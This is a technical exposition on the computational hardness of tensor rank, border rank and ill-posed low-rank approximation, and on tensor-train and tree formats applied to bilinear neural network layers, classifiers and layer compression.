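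Each variable gets a matrix that is zero except for a 2 × 2 identity block in its own pair of columns. Two of the ways to split this block into rank-one pieces matter:

```
| 1  0 |   | 1  0 |   | 0  0 |
| 0  1 | = | 0  0 | + | 0  1 |      (true)

| 1  0 |   | 1  1 |   | 0 -1 |
| 0  1 | = | 0  0 | + | 0  1 |      (false)
```

The top row of the first piece is (1, 0) for true and (1, 1) for false. Two auxiliary matrices per variable ensure that a decomposition of minimum length can include only one such row, so the variable cannot be both true and false.

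Each clause gets a matrix with three nonzero rows, u₁, u₁ − u₂ and u₁ − u₃, where u₁, u₂ and u₃ are the rows that represent its three conditions. On its own, this matrix needs three rank-one terms. If the assignment makes the second condition hold, the decomposition already contains u₂. Subtracting u₂ from the top row turns it into u₁ − u₂, a copy of the next row, so two new terms are enough. Two are also enough if the decomposition already contains u₁ or u₃.

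A satisfying assignment therefore uses four terms per variable and two per clause. Håstad shows that the rank is exactly 4n + 2m if the puzzle has a solution and larger if it has none. In his example, at least one of three variables must be true and at least one must be false. This puzzle is solvable, so its 9 × 9 × 11 tensor has rank 16.

Håstad's result is for rational numbers, but neural networks use real ones. In *Most tensor problems are NP-hard* (2009, journal version 2013), Hillar and Lim give a 2 × 2 × 2 tensor of whole numbers that can be written as a sum of two rank-one terms only by using √2, so its rank is higher over the rationals than over the reals. They also point out that Håstad's argument uses only the ordinary rules of arithmetic, so computing rank is NP-hard over the real and complex numbers too. In *The Complexity of Tensor Rank*, Schaefer and Štefankovič later showed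 that determining rank over a field has the same complexity as deciding whether systems of polynomial equations have solutions in that field.

### Eigenvectors, norms and the best single term

Hillar and Lim prove similar hardness results for several quantities besides rank that are easy to compute for matrices. Some of these quantities have a direct meaning for a bilinear layer.

An eigenvector of a third-order tensor is a nonzero x with Σ_jk A_ijk x_j x_k = λx_i for every i. If a layer has as many outputs as inputs, this is an input that the layer merely rescales, and with λ = 0 it is a nonzero input that the layer sends to zero. Deciding whether such an input exists is NP-hard. Hillar and Lim show this by encoding the problem of colouring a graph with three colours so that no edge joins two vertices of the same colour. One of their four-vertex graphs becomes, in effect, a layer with 35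 inputs and 35 outputs. (The eigenvectors of an interaction matrix are those of an ordinary matrix and are easy to compute.)

The spectral norm is the largest value of Σ_ijk A_ijk u_i v_j w_k over vectors u, v and w of length 1. For a symmetrised layer, it equals the length of the largest output that any input of length 1 can produce. The spectral norm is also NP-hard to compute. The tensors in Hillar and Lim's proof have symmetric slices, so the result applies to symmetrised layers.

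The spectral norm also determines the best approximation by a single rank-one term. For unit vectors u, v and w and a strength σ, the squared error is

‖A − σ u⊗v⊗w‖² = ‖A‖² − 2σ⟨A, u⊗v⊗w⟩ + σ²,

where ⊗ is the outer product and ⟨ , ⟩ multiplies matching entries and adds them up. The error is smallest when u, v and w attain the spectral norm and σ equals it. Finding the best rank-one term is therefore NP-hard as well, although for a matrix the singular value decomposition provides it at once.

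Hillar and Lim's result on approximating the spectral norm rules out only very fine relative accuracy, around 1/(2N²) for an input of size N. Coarser polynomial-time approximations exist, such as those that unfold the tensor into a matrix, and *From Reverse Detection--Estimation Gaps to Computational Lower Bounds for Norm Approximation* (2026) notes that NP-hardness doesn't determine how accurate the best of them could be. For rank, some recent work studies a smoothed version called asymptotic rank, the rate at which a tensor's rank grows as it is repeatedly multiplied with itself. *Asymptotic Spectral Geometry and the Complexity of Tensors* (2026) describes lower bounds on asymptotic rank that are computable in polynomial time, but these are not a full approximation algorithm.

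### What worst-case hardness means for a trained layer

If P ≠ NP, no polynomial-time algorithm computes the rank of every tensor. This doesn't imply that any particular layer is hard, because Håstad's proof uses tensors built to encode logic formulas, and nobody has shown that training produces similar tensors. Jennrich's algorithm is fast for layers with generic weights and up to d hidden units, but it doesn't cover wider layers, which may still be hard.

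Exact rank is also sensitive to tiny changes in the weights. Two units with identical rows in L and R can merge into one, but generally not if one row changes by a millionth. Training leaves small differences like this throughout the weights. It is more useful to ask how few units can closely approximate the layer, but for tensors this question raises a difficulty unrelated to computing time.

### Two units that come close but never arrive

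Consider a small network that has to compute

y₁ = 2x₁x₂ and y₂ = x₁²

using only squared units, in which L and R are the same. Three units are enough, because 2x₁x₂ = (x₁ + x₂)² − x₁² − x₂², and the unit x₁² can also feed the second output. Two are not enough. Neither output is a multiple of the other, so both squares would have to be combinations of the outputs. Every such combination has the form x₁(2ax₂ + bx₁), and this is a multiple of a square only if a = 0, which leaves x₁² alone.

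Yet two units can come as close as one likes. Take n(x₁ + x₂/n)² with output vector (1, 1/n), and subtract nx₁² with output vector (1, 0). Expanding gives

y₁ = n(x₁ + x₂/n)² − nx₁² = 2x₁x₂ + x₂²/n

y₂ = (x₁ + x₂/n)² = x₁² + 2x₁x₂/n + x₂²/n².

Every unwanted term shrinks to zero as n grows, but the two units themselves grow without limit. For the input (1, 1), where the correct outputs are 2 and 1, the numbers are:

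| n | (x₁ + x₂/n)² unit, share of y₁ | x₁² unit, share of y₁ | y₁ | y₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 12.1 | −10 | 2.1 | 1.21 |
| 100 | 102.01 | −100 | 2.01 | 1.0201 |
| 1,000 | 1,002.001 | −1,000 | 2.001 | 1.002001 |

The pair is a difference quotient, and the target is the derivative it approaches as n grows but does not equal at any finite n.

A tensor's border rank is the smallest r for which tensors of rank at most r come arbitrarily close to it. The symmetrised tensor of this map has rank 3 and border rank 2, so it has no best rank-2 approximation, because some other choice of two terms is always closer. *Tensor rank and the ill-posedness of the best low-rank approximation problem* (de Silva and Lim, 2008) showed that such tensors exist for every order above two, at every rank from 2 up to the smallest dimension, and under every way of measuring the error. No 2 × 2 × 2 tensor of real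 rank 3 has a best rank-2 approximation, and these make up about 21% of random 2 × 2 × 2 tensors. For matrices, truncating the singular value decomposition always gives a best approximation.

The divergence is unavoidable too. Suppose a sequence of rank-r approximations converges to a tensor of higher rank, with each term written as a strength times an outer product of unit vectors. If all the strengths stayed bounded, some subsequence would have every strength and every vector converge. The limit would then be a sum of r terms, contradicting its higher rank. So some strength must grow without bound, and since the total stays finite, at least one other must grow to cancel it.

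Psychometricians and chemists had already seen such runaway terms in their data and called them degenerate. De Silva and Lim warn against settling for a "good" approximation in these cases, because the computation is unstable and there is no best solution to approximate. For example, at n = 100 million, 32-bit arithmetic rounds 1 + 1/n to 1, so the two units cancel and y₁ is computed as 0 instead of 2.

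The pair with n = 100 may work perfectly well for compressing a network, but it is misleading as an explanation, because almost all of each unit's strength goes into an x₁² term in the first output, and the target's first output has no such term.

The gap is useful in other fields. *New results in canonical polyadic decomposition over finite fields* (2025) uses the same tensor as its example and explains that designers of fast matrix-multiplication algorithms can treat border rank almost as if it were rank. Border rank is also hard to compute. *Border rank lower bounds beyond weak border apolarity* (2026) calls finding it for explicit tensors "famously difficult" and develops new methods that settle three cases.

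### Two different input maps

A bilinear layer with different matrices L and R computes this map exactly with two units, (2x₁)(x₂) and (x₁)(x₁). Its raw tensor has rank 2, but the symmetrised form has rank 3, so the problem would come from symmetrising the layer and then requiring squared units.

With four inputs, however, the problem returns for ordinary bilinear units. Let

y₁ = x₁x₄ + x₂x₃ and y₂ = x₁x₂.

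Three units can compute this, one for each product, but two cannot, because every combination of the outputs that includes y₁ has an interaction matrix of rank 4, and a single unit's matrix has rank at most 2. Two units can still approximate it as closely as we like. If one computes n(x₁ + x₃/n)(x₂ + x₄/n) with output vector (1, 1/n), and the other computes −nx₁x₂ with output vector (1, 0), their sum differs from the target only by terms that vanish as n grows. So the set of functions that two bilinear units can compute also doesn't contain all of its limits.

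### Remedies and what they cost

The simplest remedy is to cap the weights, or to add a penalty on their squares to the error. Either way the weights can no longer run off to infinity, so a best approximation exists. But it depends on an arbitrary choice. A centred version of the pair above has coefficients n/2 and −n/2:

(n/2)(x₁ + x₂/n)² with output vector (1, 1/n)

−(n/2)(x₁ − x₂/n)² with output vector (1, −1/n).

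It computes y₁ exactly and y₂ with an error of only x₂²/n². That error is x₂²/400 with coefficients of size 10 and x₂²/40,000 with coefficients of size 100. Raising any cap on the coefficients would allow a better fit, so the solution found may depend more on the cap than on the layer.

Another approach is to forbid cancellation by making every entry nonnegative. Lim and Comon (2009), in *Nonnegative approximations of nonnegative tensors*, proved that a best nonnegative approximation of a nonnegative tensor always exists, answering a question that Harshman had asked. Nonnegative terms cannot cancel, so none of them can become much larger than the total. In the two-input example, the best nonnegative pair has a nonzero error, since an error of zero would mean that the rank was 2. A nonnegative decomposition may need more terms than an unrestricted one, but Qi, Comon and Lim (2016), in *Semialgebraic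 Geometry of Nonnegative Tensor Rank*, showed that the two numbers are equal for generic nonnegative tensors whose nonnegative rank is low enough. The restriction is still severe for a trained layer, because its weights have both signs and with only nonnegative entries it could not compute even x₁² − x₂².

Requiring the columns of one factor matrix to be orthogonal also prevents cancellation, because the squared strengths of the terms then add up to the squared size of the whole tensor, which bounds each term. But the number of orthogonal columns can't exceed the number of values the index takes. The language model of Pearce, Dooms and Rigg had 3,072 hidden units in 1,024 dimensions, so the constraint would require removing at least two thirds of its units.

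Lim and Comon (2012), in *Blind Multilinear Identification*, relax this requirement. They define the coherence of a factor matrix as the largest absolute cosine between two of its columns, and prove that a best approximation with R terms exists if the product of the three coherences is below 1/R. For 3,072 terms, the geometric mean of the coherences would have to be below about 0.07, but even 3,072 random directions in 1,024 dimensions have a coherence of about 0.16. The condition gives no guarantee at this width, although a best approximation may still exist because the condition is sufficient but not necessary.

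One can also accept the missing limits as solutions. *Guarantees for existence of a best canonical polyadic approximation* (2021) notes that a best approximation of given border rank always exists, but it may no longer be a list of R units. De Silva and Lim showed that the limits for two terms all have the form of the derivative above, in suitable coordinates. Tensor trains and some other formats avoid the difficulty because their ranks are matrix ranks.

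### Starting from a known decomposition

Much of this matters less for a trained layer than it did for Harshman's data. The layer's weights already are a CP decomposition, so the task is often to simplify a known decomposition rather than find one. A researcher can drop a unit, merge two similar units or refit the rest, and then compute the exact change in the tensor. This takes little compute because the inner product of two rank-one tensors is the product of three dot products. Comparing H units with R units takes about H × R of these inner products and never requires the full tensor. A simplification with an error of 1% is useful even if a better one exists, and NP-hardness doesn't prevent a researcher from checking that error.

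The researcher normally can't claim that the simplified layer has the fewest possible units. Refitting with fewer units is the same low-rank approximation problem as before, so the weights may diverge. A simple check is to compare the sum of the units' squared strengths with the squared size of the whole tensor. In the two-unit example with n = 100, these are about 20,000 and 3, so the units mostly cancel each other. The check is also worth making on the original layer, because the algebra doesn't prevent training from finding such a pair.

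A known decomposition is much less useful once layers are stacked. Multiplying out two layers with H hidden units each gives up to H³ rank-one terms, one for each combination of an upper-layer unit and an ordered pair of lower-layer units. At H = 3,072 that is about 29 billion terms, far too many to simplify one at a time.

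## Chains and trees of small tensors (1992 to 2011)

Multiplying out a stack of layers gives far too many rank-one terms, but one can instead leave the tensor as a network of small tensors and simplify it one bond at a time, where a bond is an index that joins two of the small tensors. Physicists developed methods for this in the 1990s, and numerical analysts arrived at the same methods around 2009, neither with neural networks in mind. If the network is a chain or a tree, most of the difficulties with CP rank disappear.

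### The same format, found several times

The state of 50 quantum particles, each with two possible values, is a tensor with 2^50 entries. A tensor of that size would take 9 petabytes to store (Grasedyck, Kressner and Tobler, 2013, *A literature survey of low-rank tensor approximation techniques*). In 1992 the physicist Steven White introduced the density-matrix renormalisation group (DMRG), which works through a row of particles piece by piece and keeps only a limited number of important combinations of states for each piece. It became the leading method for simulating one-dimensional quantum systems.

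The states that DMRG produces can be written simply as a product of matrices, with one matrix for each particle, and are now called matrix product states. Sierra and Martín-Delgado, in *The Density Matrix Renormalization Group, Quantum Groups and Conformal Field Theory*, credit this formulation to Östlund and Rommer. Mathematical physicists had proposed equivalent objects, called "finitely correlated states", in the same year that White introduced DMRG, but according to *Entanglement and tensor network states* (2013), no one noticed the connection until much later.

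Numerical analysts wanted to store functions of many variables, sampled on a grid. The CP format is compact, but a best approximation may not exist. The older Tucker format compresses each index separately and is stable, but it keeps a core tensor of the same order as the original. With 20 indices, each compressed to 5 values, the core has about 10^14 entries. In 2009 Ivan Oseledets and Eugene Tyrtyshnikov proposed splitting the indices recursively, from the top of a tree down. *A new scheme for the tensor representation* (Hackbusch and Kühn, 2009) independently described a similar tree, built from the bottom up. *Tensor-Train Decomposition* (Oseledets, 2011) then gave a form that needed no recursion and was the same as the physicists' matrix product.

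### The tensor train

A tensor train writes each entry of an order-d tensor as

T(i₁, i₂, …, i_d) = G₁(i₁) G₂(i₂) ⋯ G_d(i_d).

For each value of i_k, the core G_k supplies a matrix with r_{k−1} rows and r_k columns. The first matrix is a single row and the last a single column, so the product is a number. As a diagram, with four indices:

```
[ G₁ ]──[ G₂ ]──[ G₃ ]──[ G₄ ]
   |       |       |       |
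   j       k       l       m
```

The horizontal wires are the bonds, and the bond dimension r_k is the number of values that bond k takes. If every bond dimension is 1, the matrices are numbers and T has rank one.

If every index takes n values and every bond r values, the cores hold (d − 2)nr² + 2nr numbers. For 20 indices of dimension 10 and bond dimension 50, this is

18 × 10 × 2,500 + 2 × 10 × 50 = 451,000,

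while the full tensor has 10^20 entries. Adding another index multiplies the size of the full tensor by 10 but adds only 25,000 numbers to the chain.

The two-layer example from the first section, y = h₁h₂ with h₁ = x₁x₂ and h₂ = x₁² − x₂², has an order-4 tensor. As a chain, its two middle cores are

```
G₂(1) = |  0   1 |      G₂(2) = |  ½   0 |
        |  ½   0 |              |  0  −1 |

G₃(1) = |  ½   0 |      G₃(2) = |  0  −½ |
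        |  0   ¼ |              |  ¼   0 |
```

G₁ and G₄, at the ends, select a row and a column of the matrix product between them, so T(1, 1, 1, 2) is the top-right entry of G₂(1)G₃(1). That entry is ¼, which matches the full table of T.

### Bond dimension as a matrix rank

That table is the unfolding of T at the middle bond, with a row for each pair (j, k) and a column for each pair (l, m). Its third row equals its second and its fourth is minus its first, so it has rank 2. Cutting the chain at the middle bond writes this 4 × 4 matrix as a 4 × 2 matrix times a 2 × 4 matrix. A smaller bond dimension would give a product of rank less than 2, so the bond dimension must be at least 2. In general, a bond dimension is at least the rank of the unfolding at that bond. Oseledets proved that a single chain can attain this minimum at every bond.

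The minimum bond dimensions are therefore matrix ranks, which are easy to compute from the cores. The rank here is 2 because the second layer receives only two numbers, h₁ and h₂, from the first. In a bilinear stack of any depth, the rank of the unfolding at a bond is at most the number of values that pass through that bond.

A CP decomposition with R terms converts directly into a chain with bond dimension at most R, in which the middle matrices are diagonal. The bond dimension can often be much smaller. In one of Oseledets' examples, from the equations for pricing financial options on 19 assets, the natural CP form has 171 terms, but the chain needs bond dimensions of at most 11.

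### Gauge freedom

The cores themselves are not unique. For any invertible matrix W,

G₂(k) G₃(l) = (G₂(k)W)(W⁻¹G₃(l)),

so replacing G₂ by G₂W and G₃ by W⁻¹G₃ leaves every entry of T unchanged. This is gauge freedom, and every bond has its own. It is the ambiguity that Harshman wanted to escape in factor analysis. In a network, doubling h₁ and halving its weight in the next layer is a simple case, but W can also mix hidden values with each other. At a bond of dimension 50, W has 2,500 entries that anyone can choose freely.

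An individual hidden value in the middle of a stack therefore has no special status with respect to the whole tensor. An entry in one core may be large only because an entry in the neighbouring core is small. Comparing sizes within a core requires fixing the gauge first, usually by making the cores orthogonal.

### Canonical form by QR sweeps

The QR decomposition writes a matrix as M = QR, where the columns of Q are perpendicular and have length 1, and R is a small upper-triangular matrix. The method moves along the chain from left to right:

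1. Write G₁ as a matrix with a row for each value of i₁ and a column for each value of the first bond. Decompose it as Q₁R₁ and keep Q₁ as the new first core.
2. Multiply R₁ into the next core, replacing G₂(i₂) with R₁G₂(i₂). The whole tensor has not changed.
3. Write the new second core as a matrix whose rows correspond to pairs of a first-bond value and a value of i₂, and whose columns correspond to the second bond. Decompose it as Q₂R₂, keep Q₂, and multiply R₂ into the third core.
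4. Continue to the end. Every core except the last is now orthogonal, and the last holds whatever is left over.

If R is invertible, each step is a gauge change with W = R⁻¹. The result is a canonical form. Oseledets sweeps from right to left, which works equally well. Sweeping inwards from both ends can put the leftover part at any chosen place. This form is still not unique, because rotating a bond keeps the cores orthogonal.

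The benefit appears when computing the size of the tensor. The squared norm ‖T‖² is the sum of the squares of all entries, or the network contracted with a copy of itself. At the left end, this contraction contains Σ_i Q₁(i)^T Q₁(i), which is the identity matrix because the columns of Q₁ are orthonormal. The pair of cores disappears and leaves a plain wire. The second pair then disappears for the same reason, and so on:

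```
[ Q₁ ]──[ Q₂ ]──[ C ]           ┌──[ C ]
   |       |      |       =     |    |
[ Q₁ ]──[ Q₂ ]──[ C ]           └──[ C ]
```

So ‖T‖ = ‖C‖. In the chain with 20 indices, computing the norm takes a sum of 500 squares instead of 10^20. If C changes by an amount of norm ε, T also changes by exactly ε, because the same orthogonal cores surround the change in C. Without the canonical form, the neighbouring cores could magnify or shrink the error.

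Orthogonalising also protects against rounding errors. In the manual for the *htucker* software package, Kressner and Tobler (2012) subtract a random tensor from itself and compute the norm of the result, which should be zero. Contracting the network directly with a copy of itself gives a norm 1.5 × 10⁻⁸ times that of the original tensor, while orthogonalising first reduces this to 5.7 × 10⁻¹⁶.

### From chains to trees

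A tree tensor network divides a tensor's indices into two groups, then divides each group again until every index is alone. In the hierarchical Tucker format, each leaf of the tree is a matrix and each branching point is an order-3 tensor, which combines the bonds from its two children into one bond towards the root. The unrolled bilinear stack has the same structure. Every bond separates the indices below it from all the others, and its minimum dimension is again the rank of the corresponding unfolding.

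The QR sweep starts at the leaves. It replaces each leaf with its Q factor and multiplies the R factor into the parent tensor. After multiplying the R factors from both children into a branching tensor, the sweep reshapes that tensor into a matrix, with a row for each pair of child-bond values and a column for each value of the upper bond, and decomposes it the same way. At the end, every tensor except the root is orthogonal, and the norm of the root equals the norm of the full tensor.

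To see how this works, change the second layer of the example to y = h₁² + h₂², so that B is the identity matrix. As a 4 × 2 matrix, the first layer's tensor has the columns (0, ½, ½, 0) and (1, 0, 0, −1). They are already perpendicular, with lengths 1/√2 and √2, so R is diagonal and contains these lengths. Both branches pass R to the root, which becomes

R B R^T = diag(½, 2).

In the raw weights, the second layer treats h₁ and h₂ equally. In canonical form, the h₂ part of the tensor is four times as large as the h₁ part, because the tensor also reflects the sizes in the first layer.

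A chain is the extreme case of a tree that splits off one index at a time. In *An Introduction to Hierarchical (H-) Rank and TT-Rank of Tensors with Examples*, Grasedyck and Hackbusch (2011) prove that converting a chain to a tree at most squares the largest bond dimension. When a tree is converted to a chain, the increase grows with the number of indices. They construct a tensor with six two-valued indices that fits a tree with bond dimension 2, while every chain needs a bond of dimension at least 4, whatever the order of the indices. A five-layer bilinear stack has 32 input indices per output. If every bond in its tree has dimension 50, their upper bound on the chain's largest bond dimension is 50³, or 125,000. They argue, without a full proof, that trees with random entries typically reach this bound.

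### Truncating every bond

Truncating the singular value decomposition of a matrix gives a squared error equal to the sum of the squares of the dropped singular values. Grasedyck's *Hierarchical Singular Value Decomposition of Tensors* (2009) extended this kind of truncation to trees, and Oseledets' method does the same for chains.

A bond in the middle of the 20-index chain corresponds to an unfolding with 10^10 rows and 10^10 columns. This matrix is too large to decompose directly, but the canonical form makes that unnecessary. With the leftover part moved to this bond, the unfolding is USV^T, where U and V have orthonormal columns and S is a 50 × 50 matrix. S has the same nonzero singular values as the unfolding. Truncating the bond therefore means decomposing S, keeping the largest singular values, and multiplying the corresponding singular vectors into the neighbouring cores.

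One can also compute the same singular values from a Gram matrix, obtained by contracting the network with a copy of itself everywhere except at the bond. When the network below the bond is orthogonal, the eigenvalues of this matrix are the squared singular values. Kressner and Tobler start with the number 1 at the root and compute each child's Gram matrix from its parent's, so one pass down the tree gives the singular values at every bond. Dooms and colleagues later adapted these steps to bilinear stacks.

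In the small example, the singular values at the bond are ½ and 2, and the norm of the tensor is √4.25, about 2.06. Dropping h₁ gives an error of ½, or 24% of the norm, and dropping h₂ gives an error of 2, or 97%. These figures apply to the tensor as the tree stores it. Averaging over all orderings of the inputs cannot increase an error, and here it reduces the error for h₁ from 0.5 to about 0.41.

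With several bonds to truncate, the errors could in principle build up badly, but orthogonality prevents it. For a chain, the part discarded at each step is perpendicular to everything that remains, so the squared errors add as in Pythagoras' theorem. Later cuts act on a tensor that earlier cuts have already reduced, which can only make their errors smaller. If ε_k is the error of truncating bond k alone in the original tensor, then

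‖T − T'‖² ≤ ε₁² + ε₂² + … + ε_{d−1}².

The bound shows how close T' is to the best possible chain with the same bond dimensions. Call the error of that best chain ε. Its unfolding at bond k has rank at most r_k, and the singular value decomposition gives the best matrix of that rank, so ε_k can't exceed ε. Adding up the d − 1 bonds gives

‖T − T'‖ ≤ √(d − 1) ε.

A tree has 2d − 2 bonds, but the two at the root correspond to the same unfolding, so the factor is √(2d − 3). For 20 indices, the worst-case factor is about 4.4 for a chain and 6.1 for a tree. The bound also lets a user fix the accuracy in advance. For a 20-index chain, keeping the error at each bond below about 0.23% of the tensor's norm keeps the total error below 1%.

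The computation for a chain grows as dnr³. Oseledets applied the method to a tensor with 32 indices of dimension 1,024, which has about 10^96 entries. Reducing its bond dimensions from 32 to 2 took 2.3 seconds. With 64 indices of the same dimension, his computer ran out of memory.

How much a tensor can shrink depends on how quickly its singular values fall. If they are all similar, as in the original example y = h₁h₂, where both singular values are ½, any truncation causes a large error. Nothing in the algebra guarantees that a trained network's singular values will fall quickly.

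### Why a best approximation exists

Two squared units can come arbitrarily close to the map y₁ = 2x₁x₂, y₂ = x₁² but never equal it. Chains and trees don't have this problem, because their bond dimensions are matrix ranks. A matrix has rank at most r exactly when all its (r + 1) × (r + 1) subdeterminants are zero. Determinants change continuously with the entries, so if they are zero for every matrix in a convergent sequence, they are zero at the limit. The limit of tensors that fit a given chain or tree therefore fits it too. Any sequence of approximations whose errors approach the lowest possible value stays within a bounded region, so it has a convergent subsequence, and the limit of that subsequence is a best approximation.

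The canonical form also keeps the weights from diverging. The entries of the orthogonal cores can't exceed 1 in absolute value, and the remaining core has the same norm as the tensor, so there are no huge terms that cancel.

For the map above, an exact chain has bond dimension 2. With the output index first and the two input indices after it, the cores are

```
G₁(1) = (1, 0)       G₁(2) = (0, 1)

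G₂(1) = | 1  0 |     G₂(2) = | 0  1 |
        | 0  1 |             | 0  0 |

G₃(1) = | 0 |        G₃(2) = | 1 |
        | 1 |                | 0 |
```

The tensor has a 1 wherever exactly one of its three indices equals 2, and zeros elsewhere. The bond records whether a 2 has already occurred, so it needs two values, while a CP decomposition needs three terms.

A best approximation exists, but finding it can be difficult. *Certified Quantum Schrödinger Control via Hierarchical Tucker Models* (2026) notes that the problem is NP-hard for several tensor formats, and uses hierarchical truncation because it is practical and has an error bound. For most purposes, a computable answer within a known factor of the best is enough.

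### When contraction is cheap

All of this relies on contracting the network without creating a very large tensor. In a tree, one can always do this by starting at the leaves. Contracting a leaf with its input vector gives a vector on its upper bond, and a branching tensor combines two such vectors into one, so no intermediate result is larger than the original tensors. Evaluating a chain on one vector per index takes on the order of dnr² operations, about half a million in the 20-index example.

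Networks with loops can be much harder to contract. Suppose we want to count the ways to colour a graph's vertices with three colours so that neighbours always differ. At each vertex we put a dot tensor, which forces all its wires to carry the same colour. On each edge we put a 3 × 3 matrix with zeros on the diagonal and ones elsewhere. Each choice of colours contributes 1 to the contraction if it is valid and 0 if it isn't, so the contraction equals the number of valid colourings. For a triangle, the network is a ring of three such matrices, and its value is 6.

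Counting these colourings is #P-hard for general graphs, so contracting general tensor networks is #P-hard too. The class #P consists of problems that involve counting solutions, where each candidate solution can be checked quickly. Counting the solutions is at least as hard as deciding whether any exist, and probably much harder.

A network with loops can still be easy to contract. The triangle takes only two matrix multiplications and a trace, and a chain contracted with its own copy contains many loops but never has more than three wires open at once. The amount of computation depends on how many bonds are open at the same time. In a 10 × 10 grid with bond dimension 50, contracting row by row leaves ten open bonds between rows, so the intermediate tensor has 50^10, or about 10^17, entries. For grids and other networks with loops, a best approximation may also not exist, because the tensors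 they can represent need not form a closed set. Grasedyck and colleagues suggest that this may be why numerical analysts had mostly kept to trees.

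## Tensor networks as classifiers, compressed layers and generative models (from 2015)

Numerical analysts developed chains and trees of small tensors to compress tensors they already had. From about 2015, physicists and machine-learning researchers trained these networks on data by adjusting the small tensors. Some used a chain as a complete image classifier, some put one inside an ordinary neural network to save memory, and others used one to represent a probability distribution.

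### A chain that classifies images

Stoudenmire and Schwab (2016), in *Supervised Learning With Quantum-Inspired Tensor Networks*, turned each grey pixel x, which runs from 0 for white to 1 for black, into a vector of length 1:

φ(x) = (cos(πx/2), sin(πx/2))

White becomes (1, 0) and black becomes (0, 1). The whole image becomes the outer product of its pixel vectors. For two pixels this has four entries, and for the 14 × 14 images they used it has 2^196, or about 10^59. The score for a label ℓ is a weighted sum of these entries,

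f_ℓ(x) = Σ W^ℓ(s₁, …, s₁₉₆) φ_s₁(x₁) ⋯ φ_s₁₉₆(x₁₉₆),

and the classifier picks the label whose score has the largest absolute value.

If every pixel is either black or white, each pixel vector contains a single 1, so the image's score is one entry of W. An unrestricted W could therefore give each such image any score, and fitting it to some images would not help predict scores for the rest. Storing W as a matrix product state restricts it, with one core for each pixel and an extra index on one core for the label. At a bond dimension of 120, the cores hold at most about 5.9 million numbers.

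The training method adapts DMRG, which physicists use to find quantum states. It sweeps back and forth along the chain:

1. Merge the cores of two neighbouring pixels by contracting the bond between them. One of the two carries the label index.
2. For each training image, contract all the other cores with their pixel vectors. This leaves one small tensor per image, and the scores are linear in the merged core.
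3. Change the merged core by a gradient step that reduces the squared error of the scores. The target is 1 for the correct label and 0 for the others.
4. Split the merged core in two with a singular value decomposition, keeping only the largest singular values. The label index goes to the core that the next step will change.
5. Move along by one pixel and repeat.

The cores on either side are orthogonal, so the truncation in step 4 is also the best one for W as a whole. A user can set a threshold for the singular values instead of keeping a fixed number of them, which lets each bond have a different dimension.

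Stoudenmire and Schwab tested the method on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits with 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images. Two or three sweeps were usually enough. The computation grows with the cube of the bond dimension, which gives the last column here:

| Bond dimension | Test error | Computation per sweep, relative to the first row |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | about 5% | 1 |
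| 20 | 2% | 8 |
| 120 | 0.97% | 1,728 |

Increasing the bond dimension from 20 to 120 halved the error but multiplied the computation by 216. Each training step also used every training image. Neural networks usually train on small random batches, but when Stoudenmire and Schwab tried this, they couldn't match the accuracy they got using every image.

### Every product of features

In *Exponential Machines* (Novikov, Trofimov and Oseledets, 2016), the vector for each feature is simply (1, x). The entries of W are then the coefficients of an ordinary polynomial, with one term for every subset of the features. Three features give

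y = W₀₀₀ + W₁₀₀x₁ + W₀₁₀x₂ + W₀₀₁x₃ + W₁₁₀x₁x₂ + W₁₀₁x₁x₃ + W₀₁₁x₂x₃ + W₁₁₁x₁x₂x₃.

The 1 allows a term to leave a feature out, much like the constant input to a bilinear layer. With W stored as a tensor train, the output is a product of matrices,

y = (G₁(0) + x₁G₁(1)) (G₂(0) + x₂G₂(1)) ⋯ (G_d(0) + x_dG_d(1)),

which takes about r²d operations for bond dimension r, although multiplying out the brackets would give 2^d terms.

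A linear model shows how the bonds work. For three features with weights w₁, w₂ and w₃ and a bias b, the matrices are

```
(1, w₁x₁)  | 1  w₂x₂ |  | b + w₃x₃ |
           | 0   1   |  |    1     |
```

and their product is b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃. The bond needs two values to record whether a term already contains a feature, because no term may contain two. Any linear model therefore fits in a chain of bond dimension 2, and larger bond dimensions make room for interactions. Novikov and colleagues started training from a fitted linear model. On a dataset with 160 features, filling the cores with random noise stopped the training from making any progress.

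They compared ordinary gradient descent on the cores with a method that works on the whole tensor. The whole-tensor method projects the gradient onto the directions in which W can move without increasing its bond dimensions, takes a step, and truncates the result. These steps don't depend on the gauge. On the dataset with 160 features, where W has 2^160 entries, the whole-tensor method was about 20 times faster, but the model overfitted.

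In a synthetic test, the target was a sum of 20 products, each of six features chosen from 30. The measure was the area under the curve (AUC), which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking. Logistic regression and a small ReLU network scored 0.50. A chain of bond dimension 16 and a sixth-order model based on the CP decomposition both reached 0.96, and the CP model took about 20% less time to train. On real film ratings, the chain scored 0.784 and logistic regression 0.782, so modelling high-order interactions made almost no difference there.

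### Compressing a single layer

Novikov, Podoprikhin and colleagues (2015), in *Tensorizing Neural Networks*, used a tensor train to store one weight matrix inside an ordinary ReLU network. They write each row number i and each column number j as a string of digits, and give each pair of matching digits its own core:

W(i, j) = G₁(i₁, j₁) G₂(i₂, j₂) ⋯ G_d(i_d, j_d)

The bond dimensions of this chain are unrelated to the usual rank of the matrix. For example, an identity matrix has full rank, but all its bonds have dimension 1 because i equals j exactly when every pair of digits matches.

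They tested this on VGG-16, a network that classifies photographs. Its first fully connected layer has 25,088 inputs and 4,096 outputs, which makes about 103 million weights. They wrote the input number with six digits taking 2, 7, 8, 8, 7 and 4 values, and the output number with six digits taking 4 values each. At bond dimension 2, the cores hold

16 + 112 + 128 + 128 + 112 + 32 = 528

numbers, so the layer shrinks by a factor of 194,622. The whole network shrinks by a factor of only 3.9, because the other layers keep all their weights. The errors below are for the ImageNet photograph collection, and count the images whose correct label is not among the five highest scores.

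| What replaces the original layers | Compression of those layers | Compression of the network | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 1 | 11.2% |
| First layer: chain, bond dimension 4 | 50,972 | 3.9 | 11.2% |
| First layer: chain, bond dimension 2 | 194,622 | 3.9 | 11.5% |
| First layer: chain, bond dimension 1 | 713,614 | 3.9 | 12.8% |
| First two layers: chains, bond dimension 4 | 37,732 | 7.4 | 12.3% |
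| First layer: matrix of rank 5 | 704 | 3.9 | 53.9% |
| First layer: matrix of rank 50 | 70 | 3.7 | 14.9% |

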